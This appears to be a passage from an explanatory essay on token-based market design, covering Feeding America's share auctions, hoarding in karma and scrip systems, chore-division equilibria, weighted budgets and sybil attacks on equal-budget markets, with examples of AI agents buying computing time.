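In the Choice System, food banks bid for truckloads with a currency called *shares*, which they can't exchange for money. Bidding closes at noon and 4 p.m. Central Time on weekdays, and Feeding America lists every load at least two hours before. Bids are sealed because large food banks could otherwise assign someone to outbid the rest at the last second. The highest bidder pays what it bid. Prendergast argued for charging the second-highest bid, which reduces the need to guess what others will do, but the committee preferred the simpler rule. At midnight,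 all the shares spent that day go back to the food banks, with more going to those in areas with more poverty.

Several other rules protect small food banks or deal with unwanted food:

- **Credit.** Food banks with below-median allocations can borrow shares without interest to bid on expensive loads. At least half of their nightly shares then go towards the debt until they have paid it off.
- **Joint bids.** Food banks that can't use a whole truckload can bid together and split it.
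- **Negative prices.** A food bank can bid as low as −2,000 shares, which means it receives 2,000 shares for taking the load away. This keeps donors happy when nobody wants their food.
- **Resale.** A food bank with a surplus from local donors can auction it to the others and keep the shares.

From 2008 to 2011, about 11% of winning bids used credit. Joint bids made up less than 2%, but a few food banks relied on them heavily. Feeding America also offered to have an employee bid for any food bank that found the auctions intimidating, but food banks accepted only when a director was on vacation.

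Prices showed how much food banks' needs differed from what the old system assumed. One pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with good local donors bought small amounts of expensive food, while those with few donors bought large amounts of cheap food.

The queue had distributed 200 to 220 million pounds of food a year. Supply rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year of the Choice System, and food banks' own surpluses contributed about 12 million pounds a year. A later paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022), puts the total increase in donations at over 100 million pounds. Prendergast estimates that reallocating the food raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that getting food from closer by saved another $16 million. The increase in donations is weaker evidence for the auction than the change in who bought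 what, because donations could have grown for other reasons.

Altmann (2023), in *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design*, estimated that the overall benefit of the switch was equal to that of a 17.1% increase in the quantity of food. The newer version, *Choice by Design*, raises this to 32.7%. Both rely on a model of how food banks bid, because nobody outside a food bank can see what is in its warehouse. Such a large revision suggests that the figure depends heavily on the model. The newer paper also estimates that on average about 88% of food banks are better off than they would be under the queue.

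Altmann attributes 36% of the gain to letting food banks show how much they want each load, and 48% to auctioning many loads at once. Under the queue, food banks didn't know when their next offer would come, so they were about three times as willing to accept whatever they were offered. If a market for AI agents sold each hour of computing as soon as it became free, buyers would likewise have to choose without knowing what else was coming.

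The system has changed since Prendergast's first study. In 2015 Feeding America stopped allocating fresh produce through the auctions and began sending it to one or two urban food banks that had been taking almost all of it. Between 2014 and 2017, 34% of loads sold at zero or negative prices, but good loads can still be very expensive. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* describes a Missouri food bank looking for baby formula during a government shutdown. It won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares, but a New York food bank paid 40,000 for the formula, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account.

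Prendergast gives two main reasons why the Choice System works. First, more than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that saves its shares won't have to wait long for something it wants. Second, food banks expect to operate for decades. Computing time easily meets the first condition, but a person who needs an agent for one big project doesn't meet the second.

### Hoarding, token supply, last days and newcomers

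Some food banks hardly ever spend their shares. Feeding America stops giving a food bank more once it has 200,000 shares, because it doesn't seem to need them. The unspent shares mostly helped the other food banks by keeping prices low. Food banks that bought mainly cheap food got 66% more of it than under the old system, and 10% more of the expensive kind.

Hoarding is more dangerous when someone saves enough to buy everything for a while. In the 2000s, researchers ran an auction called Mirage to share a network of sensors at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. To limit hoarding, Mirage taxed balances above a user's normal level and returned the proceeds to the other users. Karma markets can use a similar tax. But the tax falls equally on hoarders and people saving for a rare emergency, and it would have made it even harder for the Missouri food bank to save for baby formula. Capping balances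 well above the price of the most expensive item does less harm. The operator should watch what fraction of all tokens the largest balances hold, and whether one person could win every auction for a week.

In a market with free bidding, the total number of tokens hardly matters, because doubling every balance would double bids and prices too. But people need enough tokens for their bids to reflect differences in urgency. If they hold only one or two whole tokens each, many auctions will end in ties.

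The total number of tokens matters much more in *scrip systems*, where prices are fixed. In a babysitting club, for example, parents might earn one token for each evening they babysit and spend one for each evening they go out. Kash, Friedman and Halpern analyzed such systems in *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2007). With too few tokens, many people who want a service can't pay for it. Adding tokens helps until people have so many that nobody wants to earn more and the system crashes. Hoarders usually make others worse off by taking tokens out of use, but they also make a crash less likely. If an operator issues tokens to replace the hoarded ones, the system may crash when the hoarders start spending. Warning signs are many empty accounts when tokens are scarce and unanswered requests when there are too many.

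Sudden changes in supply cause trouble even with free bidding, because people use past prices to decide what to bid. So when the amount of food in the Choice System rises by 5%, Feeding America increases the number of shares by 5%. The designers also limited negative prices by not allowing negative bids for produce. Produce was so plentiful that food banks might have been paid more shares for taking it than they spent on everything else that day, and the midnight redistribution would then have taken shares away from everyone.

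If the market has a known end, tokens lose their value as it approaches. Suppose day 4 in the karma example were the last. Everyone would bid their whole balance, which is 12 tokens for Ana, 15 for Ben and 9 for Carla. Carla would lose even if she were the only one with an urgent task. This problem usually shows up as a sharp rise in prices near the end. An operator can avoid it by running the market indefinitely or letting balances carry over into the next period, but a person who plans to leave still has an incentive to spend all their tokens first.

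Newcomers create the opposite problem. If Dan joins the karma market after day 4 with no tokens and the price stays at 6, he receives 3 tokens a day. He needs two days to afford a slot and three to reach the average balance of 9. Giving him tokens when he joins solves this, but also rewards anyone who can open a second account or who spends everything, leaves and joins again. Credit like Feeding America's would let Dan bid on his first day and repay the loan from his share of later payments, as long as he couldn't escape the debt by rejoining under another name.

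## Dividing chores and other burdens

Feeding America gives food banks shares for taking loads that nobody wants, but any food bank can decline. Other burdens have to go to someone. In *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017), Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues give the examples of housework, job shifts, teaching loads and noxious facilities that cities must share. Tomašev and colleagues mention the carbon footprint of running AI agents and the local side effects of what agents do for their users. They don't propose a market for these burdens, but economists have worked out how such a market would work.

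### Earning tokens instead of spending them

In a market for burdens, which economists call *chores* or *bads*, everyone must earn the same number of tokens. Each chore pays a wage, and someone who does half of it earns half the wage. Each person picks the least unpleasant combination that earns the required tokens. The market is in equilibrium when these choices add up to all the chores.

Equal requirements prevent envy for the same reason that equal budgets do. Ben could have met his requirement by doing Ana's chores, so he can't prefer them to his own. The equilibrium is also efficient, by the reverse of the argument for goods. If another division helped someone and hurt nobody, its total wages would have to be lower, which is impossible because the chores and their wages are the same.

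Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide two chores, x and y, and can split both as finely as they like. Doing all of x has a *disutility*, or cost in unpleasantness, of 1 for Ana and 3 for Ben. For y it is 3 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Each must earn 1 token, so the two wages add up to 2. There are three equilibria:

| Wage of x / y | Ana does | Ben does | Disutility (Ana / Ben) | Product of disutilities |
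|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | All of x | All of y | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 / 1.5 | All of x, a third of y | Two thirds of y | 2 / ⅔ | 1⅓ |
| 1.5 / 0.5 | Two thirds of x | All of y, a third of x | ⅔ / 2 | 1⅓ |

In the second row, y pays three times as much as x. This exactly makes up for Ana's greater dislike of y, so she is willing to do either. Ben earns his token by doing two thirds of y, and Ana does the rest. The third row is the same, with the two people and the two chores swapped. No other wages work. For example, if y paid more than three times as much as x, both people would do only y, leaving x undone.

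All three equilibria are envy-free and efficient, but Ana and Ben will care a lot about which one they get. In the second row, Ana is no better off than if each of them had done half of everything, and Ben gets all the gain from specializing.

If x and y were goods with the same numbers as values, there would be only one equilibrium. A chores market can have several because people want to earn a fixed amount, so a higher wage can make them do less. For example, when the wage for y rises from 1 to 1.5, Ben stops sooner.

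As with goods, the division depends only on how hard each person finds one chore relative to another, so an injury that made both chores twice as hard for Ben wouldn't reduce his work. Anyone who stays out of a chores market leaves more work for everyone else, so the operator needs some way to enforce the earning requirement.

### Why exemptions are not ordinary goods

Bogomolnaia and colleagues explain that turning chores into goods by selling exemptions from them doesn't remove the difficulty, because nobody can use more than one full exemption from the same chore.

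In the example, there is one exemption from x and one from y, and each person values an exemption as much as they dislike the chore. Suppose the exemptions are priced at 0.5 and 1.5 tokens, and each person has 1 token. The exemption from x gives Ben more value per token, but a second one would be useless to him, so he buys one and spends his other half token on a third of the exemption from y. Ana buys the remaining two thirds. The market clears, and the result is the second row of the table. If exemptions from x were an ordinary good, Ben would try to buy two when only one exists, and the price would have to rise.

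With ten people, there would be nine exemptions from each chore, and each person could hold at most one of them. A solver for ordinary goods leaves this limit out.

### How many equilibria there can be

For finely divisible goods with additive values, the equilibrium maximizes the product of everyone's utilities. Minimizing the product of disutilities doesn't work for chores, because the product is zero whenever one person does nothing. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that the equilibria for chores are the *critical points* of this product among the efficient divisions in which everyone bears some burden. These include local minima, such as the even division in the example, and local maxima, such as the two lopsided ones.

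Dividing m chores between two people can produce up to 2m − 1 equilibria with different disutilities, and dividing two chores among n people can produce up to 2n − 1. The number can grow exponentially in larger problems.

*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that shows why. Suppose six people must divide five chores. Each of the first five people has a different easiest chore, with a disutility of 1, and the other four chores have a disutility of 3 each for them. For the sixth person, every chore has a disutility of 1. In one equilibrium, the sixth person does a sixth of every chore, and the others each do the rest of their easiest chore. In another, the sixth person does half of the first person's easiest chore and nothing else, so the other four people get no help. The sixth person can help any group of one to five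 people, which makes 31 equilibria. The sixth person's total disutility ranges from ½ to ⅚ across these equilibria.

### Choosing one equilibrium

The operator needs a rule for choosing among the equilibria, and should preferably announce it before anyone reports their preferences. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest the median equilibrium when there are only two people or two chores, because the efficient and envy-free divisions then lie along a line. For larger problems, they suggest the equilibrium with the highest product of disutilities, which is almost always unique.

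These rules choose different divisions for Ana and Ben. The median is the even division, while the two lopsided divisions tie for the highest product. A small change in Ana's report breaks the tie. If she reports a disutility of 3.1 for y, the product rule assigns her all of x and about a third of y, for a true disutility of about 2. If she reports 2.9, it assigns her two thirds of x and none of y, for a true disutility of ⅔. The product rule therefore gives her more of y when she says she dislikes it more, so the median seems clearly better here.

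Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that, with at least four people and two chores, no rule that always picks one outcome can be efficient, envy-free and continuous. *Continuous* means that small changes in the reports cause only small changes in people's disutilities. The efficient and envy-free divisions can form several separate clusters, and an efficient and envy-free rule sometimes has to jump from one to another. This is a serious weakness for AI agents that estimate a person's dislikes from limited evidence, since a small error in the estimate could greatly change that person's workload.

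Removing a chore can also hurt someone. Suppose Ana and Ben have the even division when chore x becomes unnecessary. If neither may do worse than under an equal split, each now does half of y, and Ana's disutility rises from 1 to 1.5, which gives her a reason to keep x from being removed. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that every efficient rule that picks one outcome and guarantees people their equal-split level has this problem. In the market for goods with additive values, extra goods never hurt anyone.

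The main alternative is the *egalitarian rule*, which selects an efficient division in which everyone bears the same fraction of the disutility they would have from doing all the chores. Ana and Ben would each bear a quarter, which is again the even division. The rule gives everyone a definite disutility that varies smoothly with the reports, but it doesn't rule out envy. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike the chores they expect to do. Bogomolnaia and colleagues still consider it the more practical way to divide chores, and that seems right for groups of more than two people unless avoiding envy is essential.

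### Mixtures of goods and burdens

Many real divisions include both goods and chores. Partners who dissolve a business must share its debts as well as its assets, and one teacher may love a class that the others dread. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that such a mixture behaves like a market for goods or like a market for chores, depending on whether some division would leave everyone better off than having nothing to divide.

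Suppose Ana and Ben also share 100 hours of computing, which are worth 3 in total to either of them. If each does their easy chore and takes half the hours, both come out 0.5 ahead. The operator therefore gives each person a budget of 1 token. The hours cost 6 tokens in total and each chore pays 2, so Ana earns 2 tokens, adds her budget, and buys 50 hours. In such cases, everyone's final utility is unique and easy to compute. (Anyone who could never benefit from the mixture does nothing and receives nothing.)

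If the hours were worth only 1 in total, the same division would leave each person with a net loss of 0.5. Each would then have to earn 1 token more than they spent, and several equilibria could exist, as with chores alone. If the hours were worth exactly 2, everyone would break even. The competitive division therefore never makes some people better off and others worse off than if there had been nothing to divide.

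The same prices work when people disagree about what counts as a chore. An item that at least one person likes has a positive price, and only people who like it receive it. The teacher who loves the class that others dread pays tokens for it. If everybody dislikes a class, whoever teaches it receives tokens.

### Computing the wages

Fast algorithms can find an exact equilibrium for finely divisible goods with additive values. For chores, two papers from November 2026 give strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (Liu, Ma and colleagues) and *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores* (Kroer, Mehta and Nan) independently prove that finding an exact equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called CLS, for "continuous local search". Problems in this class always have a solution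 that a search can reach through small improvements, but the search may need an enormous number of improvements.

Other researchers had already shown that it is this hard to find a point in a box from which no small step increases a given quadratic function. For any such function, Liu and colleagues construct a chores market whose equilibrium wages give such a point. The wage of one chore relative to that of a reference chore gives each coordinate. A fast algorithm for finding equilibrium wages would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

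Both constructions give people unequal earning requirements. In the one by Kroer and colleagues, some people must earn 1 token and others 2<sup>k</sup>, which can be enormous. So neither proof directly settles the case of equal requirements, though nobody has published a fast exact algorithm for that case either.

An operator can often avoid the difficulty. Exact algorithms are fast when the number of people or the number of chores is small and fixed. They can also list the disutilities in every equilibrium, so the operator can apply a published rule for choosing among them. Kroer and colleagues add a fast exact method for cases in which two common factors explain everyone's disutilities. For example, each chore might have a duration and a level of dirtiness, and people might differ only in how much they mind each. Its number of steps grows in proportion to nm(n + m) for n people and m chores,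 so a market with a thousand of each would be manageable.

Other algorithms find approximate equilibria in time that grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. They are fast enough for an error of 1% but too slow for one part in a trillion. For most operators, the choice between equilibria will probably matter more than this extra precision. An approximate algorithm returns whichever equilibrium it happens to reach, which could be the one that gives Ben all the gain.

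### Chores that cannot be split

If a chore such as a night shift can't be split, exact envy-freeness may be impossible. For chores, envy-freeness up to one item (EF1) means that a person's envy would disappear if one chore were removed from their *own* bundle, not from the bundle they envy.

For indivisible goods, maximizing the product of utilities gives a division that is both EF1 and efficient. No similar method is known for chores, and for years nobody could show that such a division always exists. In *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, Mahara (2025) proved that it does when each person's total burden is the sum of the burdens of their chores. The proof gives each person a weight and assigns each chore to someone whose weighted burden for it is lowest, which makes the division efficient. That lowest weighted burden serves as the chore's wage. A fixed-point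 theorem then shows that some weights balance people's wages well enough for a second procedure to find an EF1 division. Mahara also gives an algorithm that is fast when the number of people is fixed, and extends the results to people with unequal entitlements.

EF1 can permit a lot of envy if the chore that someone imagines removing is a large one. A stricter standard, *EFX*, requires envy to disappear whichever chore is removed, even the smallest. He and Tao (2026), in *EFX for Additive Chores*, show that this is sometimes impossible with four or more people. Their example has 13 chores:

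| | Three large chores | Five chores of type B | Five chores of type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each to Ana and Ben | 20 | 1 | 7 |
| Cost of each to Carla and Dan | 20 | 7 | 1 |

He and Tao first show that nobody can take two large chores, so one person, say Ana, takes none. To keep the others from envying her too much, she must take at least three chores of each small type, a total burden of at least 24. Without her smallest chore, her burden would still be at least 23. At most two chores of type C are left for the other three people, so at least one of them has none. That person has a large chore and at most two of type B. Ana would find that burden no greater than 22, so she still envies that person.

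*Existence of 2-EFX Allocations of Chores* (2025) shows that an approximate version of EFX is possible, in which, after any one of a person's chores is removed, they think their remaining burden is at most twice anyone else's. But He and Tao found cases with only two levels of burden in which EFX divisions exist and all of them are inefficient, meaning that another division would help someone and hurt nobody. An operator who wants to promise both efficiency and fairness should therefore promise EF1.

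## Setting equal or weighted budgets

Only equal budgets rule out envy whatever people's tastes are, but most pseudo-markets still run with unequal ones. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) studies a version of the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, and all its results except those on fairness also hold for unequal budgets, as long as budgets don't depend on the preferences people report. If an agent could get more tokens by reporting that its person badly wants computing time, every agent would report that.

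### Reasons to give some people more

Unequal budgets are easiest to justify when a participant represents many people. *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2021) mentions US states, whose populations differ. If Ana's agent acts for a household of four and Ben's acts only for Ben, giving Ana's agent four times the budget of Ben's treats all five people equally. A household could invent members to get a larger budget, so the count shouldn't come from the household.

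Partners who have invested different amounts have different claims to the resources. If Ana paid for half the servers, she may complain that equal token budgets give away what was hers, and a larger budget would address that. But weighting budgets by contribution brings back the differences in wealth that tokens were supposed to remove. People can also inflate their contributions by adding machines nobody needs, unless the operator counts only the hours that others used.

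In charity, the usual reason for unequal budgets is need. *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation* (Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of countries with different claims to humanitarian aid. Dworkin's insurance argument supports a larger budget for Ben if blindness doubles the computing time he needs. If budgets depend on need, someone who doesn't gain from a high estimate has to measure it.

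Universities favor senior students. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to Bissias and colleagues, doctoral students come before master's students, who come before final-year undergraduates. An advantage of this is that everyone who stays becomes senior in turn, so unequal budgets each year can add up to equal budgets over a whole degree. Some definitions of seniority are easier to game than others. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (Kornbluth and Kushnir, 2024) reports that some universities use year of study, some use credits earned and some use time left until graduation. Time left until graduation is easier to game than year of study, because a student could announce an early graduation date and then stay on.

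Equal budgets avoid these measurements and the arguments about them. That is a good reason to start from equality and require anyone who wants unequal weights to justify them with facts the operator can check. Whoever decides the weights should fix them before seeing any reports, since otherwise they could pick weights that help their friends.

### Feeding America's Goal Factor

Feeding America sets food banks' budgets in proportion to their *Goal Factor*, which Prendergast describes as roughly the number of poor people in a food bank's area, compared with the national average. The formula allows for different rates of food bank use among people below the poverty line, those up to 25% above it, and those between 25% and 85% above it. The Goal Factor determines both a food bank's initial budget and its portion of the shares spent each day, which Feeding America redistributes at midnight. If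 food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, a food bank with 2% of the total Goal Factor gets 200 back.

Feeding America's guide for donors (2024) and KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) both describe budgets that still depend on need.

Because the weight is mostly a head count, it gives poor people in different places about the same purchasing power, but not the same amount of food. The old queue was meant to give food banks equal pounds per client. Between 2005 and 2011, a quarter of food banks got less than half that amount and another quarter got twice as much, because food banks could now choose what to buy and how much to save.

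The Goal Factor ignores what a food bank gets from its own donors, even though that affects how much more it needs. Feeding America had no data on these donations, and counting them would have given food banks a reason to hide them or stop seeking them. Poverty figures measure need less precisely, but a food bank can't change them.

Three food bank directors sat on a committee that could grant extra shares for needs the formula missed, such as those after a hurricane or a factory closure. When Prendergast wrote in 2017, no food bank had ever appealed to the committee.

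### What a 20% larger budget buys

Suppose Ana has a budget of 1.2 and Ben has 1, and both want the same machine and nothing else. In a lottery market, the machine's price is 2.2, so Ana buys a 54.5% chance of getting it and Ben buys a 45.5% chance, in proportion to their budgets.

In a market for whole items, the price must be above 1 and at most 1.2, so Ana gets the machine. If the market runs every week with fresh budgets, she gets it every week. A budget of 1.001 would give her the same result. A-CEEI assigns such small differences at random, but if the operator permanently gives Ana the larger budget, she has strict priority.

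The effect changes when there are more copies. Suppose both people want as many identical machines as they can get:

| Machines for sale | A price that clears the market | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 |
| 22 | 0.1 | 12 | 10 |

If Ana has 120 tokens and Ben has 100, Ana's extra tokens win her the machine when there is only one, but make no difference when there are two. A larger budget gives her a proportionally larger share only when each item costs a small part of a budget. An operator with a single machine can still weight the two people proportionally by drawing lots for the larger budget, with odds of 12 to 10 in Ana's favor. The operator can also let them save tokens. If the machine costs 10 tokens a day, Ana can afford 12 of the next 22 days and Ben can afford 10.

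The larger budgets that Wharton gives second-year students fall somewhere in between. A first-year who badly wants one popular course can usually still buy it by filling the rest of the schedule with cheap ones, unless it costs more than a first-year's whole budget. The same bonus would be much harsher on participants with smaller budgets in a market where everyone wanted one big item.

### Favoring someone through prices

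Doubling Ben's budget has the same effect as halving every price he pays. He et al. use this equivalence in their proofs, and it also suggests a narrower way to help Ben. If he needs extra hours of computing but gets as much out of a priority slot as anyone else, the operator could halve only his price for hours. A larger budget would buy him extra slots as well. But unlike a larger budget, halving one price would make Ana and Ben face different relative prices, so they might both gain from a trade that the market doesn't make.

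Yinghua He and colleagues use extreme price differences in a mechanism for allocating things like school places and dormitory rooms, where siblings, neighbors or current residents have priority. Each item has a priority cutoff. People above the cutoff can get the item free, people at the cutoff pay its price, and people below it face an infinite price. With equal budgets, everyone with the same priority for an item has the same opportunity to get it.

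Kornbluth and Kushnir extend this to bundles of whole courses. Their solver searches for one number per course and calculates each priority level's price from it. Suppose budgets range from 1 to 1.05 and each step up in priority takes 1.1 off the price, down to a minimum of zero. If a course's number is 1.5, students at the lowest level face a price of 1.5, which they can't afford. Students one level up pay 0.4, and those at higher levels pay nothing. Changing this one number moves both the cutoff and the price, so adding priority levels doesn't make the search larger. Kornbluth and Kushnir prove that the limit on the clearing error is the same as in A-CEEI, however many levels there are.

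Priority suits a claim to a particular item, while a larger budget is better for a general claim. An engineering student who needs one course to graduate should get priority for that course, because she might spend extra tokens on a film class instead. But if fourth-years have priority in every course, they pay tokens only for courses that fourth-years alone could fill. Every other course is free to them, so they have no reason to give up a seat they barely want.

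People can decline to use their priority, but they can't trade it. In an example from Kornbluth and Kushnir, Ana prefers course A but has priority in B, while Ben prefers B but has priority in A. Each course has one seat. At one set of equilibrium prices, each gets the course they have priority in, although both would rather swap. Other equilibrium prices would give both their first choice, so the solver could look for those instead. But if Carla also wants A, ranks between Ben and Ana for it, and comes last for B, the solver can't make the swap, because it would give Ana a seat to which Carla has the better claim.

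Kornbluth and Kushnir tested their mechanism on 6,023 students and 756 courses at a private US university, estimating preferences from the courses students ended up in. They compared it with a version of a system many universities use, in which students choose in order of seniority and some seats are reserved for particular groups. Under that system, about 17% of students would have gained by taking a seat that went to someone with lower priority. The priority-based market prevents this. It also left about 500 fewer students envying someone of equal or lower priority.

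The gains in satisfaction were smaller. About half the students got the same schedule under all four mechanisms in the study, probably because only about one course in nine was full. Among the rest, 38% did better under the priority-based market and 27% did worse.

### Fairness when entitlements differ

If Ana is entitled to nine times as much as Ben, he may prefer her bundle even when the allocation is fair. *Weighted envy-freeness* therefore requires that each person value their own bundle, divided by their weight, at least as highly as anyone else's bundle divided by that person's weight. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (Segal-Halevi, 2017) shows that an equilibrium always meets this condition if goods are finely divisible and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods. With a ninth of Ana's budget, Ben could have bought a ninth of her bundle, so his own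 must be worth at least that much to him. In the earlier market with budgets of 180 and 20, Ben's bundle was worth 30 to him, and a ninth of Ana's was worth about 19.

When items can't be divided, the test can be impossible to pass. Ben has a 45.5% claim to the single machine but gets nothing. Researchers have therefore tried allowing an error of one item, but the different ways of doing this can conflict. Suksompong's *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Items* gives an example with ten identical items and ten people, nine with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 100. If weighted envy has to disappear when one item is removed from the envied bundle, everyone must get exactly one item. If everyone has to come within one item of their proportional share, the person with the large weight must get at least nine. The operator has to choose between protecting people with small claims and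 giving people with large claims close to their proportional share.

A weighted draft satisfies the first of these conditions when each person's value for a set of items is the sum of their values for the individual items. The next pick always goes to whoever has had the fewest picks relative to their weight. With weights of 1, 2 and 4 for Ana, Ben and Carla, the first seven picks could go Ana, Ben, Carla, Carla, Ben, Carla, Carla.

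Maximizing a weighted product of utilities is less reliable. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige imagine dividing three items among Ana, Ben and Carla. Two items are good, and the third is worth very little to Carla and nothing to Ana and Ben. The product is zero unless Ana and Ben each get a good item, so maximizing it gives Carla the third item even if she has by far the largest entitlement.

An equilibrium with unequal budgets avoids that result, if one exists. *Competitive Equilibria with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets*, by Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, studies *generic* budgets, which have no exact coincidences such as two being equal. They and Segal-Halevi show that generic budgets guarantee an equilibrium with up to three items, or with four items and at most three people. With more items or people, some markets have no equilibrium. Such markets may be rare in practice. Babaioff, Nisan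 and Talgam-Cohen found none in a computer search of small two-person markets, or in larger ones built from real preferences.

The equilibrium also protects participants with larger budgets. Suppose Ana's budget is at least twice Ben's, and she values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. However she divides her bundle in two, one of the parts will be worth at least as much to her as Ben's whole bundle. For example, if three items are worth 4, 6 and 7 to her, she can't end up with the items worth 4 and 6 while Ben gets the one worth 7, because each of her items would be worth less to her than his.

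When there is no equilibrium, the operator can use the *AnyPrice share*, which Babaioff, Ezra and Feige devised. Ana's budget is her fraction of the total entitlement. An opponent sets item prices that add up to 1, trying to leave her with as little value as possible, and she buys the best bundle she can afford. Her AnyPrice share is the value she can be sure of getting. Suppose her budget is 0.4 and she values five items at 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the best item costs at most 0.4, she can buy it and get 2. If it costs more, the three items worth 1 cost less than 0.6 together, so she can buy the cheapest two and again get 2. She can't be sure of more, because the opponent could price each item at a fifth of its value to her, and 0.4 would then buy at most 2.

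Everyone gets at least their AnyPrice share in an equilibrium, because the opponent could have chosen the equilibrium prices. Without an equilibrium, it may be impossible to give three or more people their full shares, but Babaioff, Ezra and Feige prove that everyone can get at least three fifths of their share if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. If there is only one machine, Ana's and Ben's shares are both zero, so this result gives them no guarantee of any value, and respecting their claims requires a lottery or taking turns.

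*Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) proves that everyone can have the full share if each entitlement is tiny and the entitlements sum to slightly less than 1. If they sum to 0.9, the proof requires each entitlement to be at most about 1/900,000. An operator with a million users could therefore promise the full share, but a university department could promise only three fifths of it.

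## Giving each person exactly one budget

Equal budgets are fair only if each person gets just one. Suppose 100 people with the same tastes share 10,000 hours of computing, and the operator gives every account 100 tokens. If Ana opens nine extra accounts, she holds 10/109 of all the tokens. Her hours rise from 100 to about 917, and everyone else's fall to about 92. Security researchers call opening extra accounts in this way a *sybil attack*.

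The other 99 people each lose only eight hours and may never notice. The envy test doesn't detect the cheating, because all 109 accounts have the same budget and none would gain by swapping. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, proves for a related market that an allocation can be fair between accounts but unfair between the people who own them. Honest people would also soon feel pressure to cheat, because if everyone but Ben opened nine extra accounts, he would get only about ten hours.

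Extra accounts also weaken the protection that large markets offer against misreporting. Nag studies an exchange in which people bring their own goods, so splitting an account creates no new wealth. Even there, the gains from misreporting vanish in a large market only if each person's share of the accounts shrinks towards zero. Someone who keeps 9.2% of the accounts as the market grows can still move prices in their favor. The proof assumes that small changes in reports move prices only slightly.

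### Why money markets are less exposed

Splitting $100 among ten accounts still leaves $100, so fake accounts don't help a buyer when every unit has the same price. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) shows that this changes when larger purchases cost more per unit. If the price of a purchase is the square of the number of hours, ten hours cost 100 from one account but only 50 when split evenly between two. A token market that used such prices to discourage bulk buying would give people a second reason to open extra accounts, besides getting extra budgets.

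People can also gain by using false names in some auctions for money. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, describe an auction in which each winner pays the smallest amount they could have bid and still won. Suppose Ben would pay $100 for two items together, and Ana would pay $80. If Ana bids honestly, she loses. If she bids $80 for each item under a separate name, both names win, and each pays only $20. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied this kind of fraud and proved that no auction for bundles can both prevent it and always be efficient. But Ana still needs real money to pay for what she wins in an auction, whereas in an equal-budget market the operator gives her another budget with each account.

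### How the gain depends on the goods

The table shows what nine extra accounts do for Ana in different markets with 100 people who have the same tastes.

| What the operator divides | With one account | With ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 100 hours | 917 hours |
| One machine, by lottery | 1% chance | 9.2% chance |
| Ten morning slots, if she can use only one | 10% chance of a slot | 63% chance of a slot |
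| Ten morning slots, if she can resell spares | 0.1 slots on average | 0.92 slots on average |
| Chores | 1% of the work | 9.2% of the work |

If Ana can use only one slot and can't resell the others, she gains less from extra accounts, because sometimes several of them win and the spare slots go to waste. Replacing lottery shares with slightly unequal random budgets doesn't solve the problem, because ten accounts give her ten chances to draw the largest budget. She gains nothing from extra accounts if the item she wants is already free. She also gains little if the goods are useful only to the person named on them, as with a course that checks students' identities at the exam.

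With chores, people gain by holding fewer accounts rather than more, because each account adds to the amount they must earn. The operator then has to check that everyone has at least one.

Karma markets reward people for opening fake accounts, even if those accounts never bid. If three people split 12 tokens a day, each gets 4. If Ana opens a second account, each account gets 3, so she receives 6 tokens a day while the others drop to 3. She can't combine the two balances in one bid, but she can always bid from whichever account has more tokens.

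### Doing without identity checks

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur proved that an operator without a trusted authority can't reliably tell people apart by testing their computers, except under conditions he considered unrealistic for large systems. Suppose every account must solve a puzzle within a minute. The operator must test all accounts at once, since otherwise Ana can use the same machine for one account after another. Even then, if Ana has 50 times as much computing power as the weakest participant, she can pass as 50 people, which is the kind of advantage equal budgets were supposed to cancel.

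Letting members vouch for newcomers has a similar weakness. If three members must vouch for each newcomer, anyone who controls three accounts can admit as many more accounts as they like. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur's remedy, a trusted authority, usually needs a manual or in-person check to make sure nobody enrolls twice. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

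Another approach is to allow fake accounts but make them useless. A mechanism is *false-name-proof* if nobody gains by using several names. This is a demanding requirement. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that in a vote between two options, the best such rule is to choose an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise toss a coin. Even if 100 people want one option and one person wants the other, each option has a 50% chance. Choosing a random voter's favorite isn't false-name-proof, because using extra names raises a voter's chance of being picked. Random serial dictatorship fails for the same reason, although it is strategy-proof.

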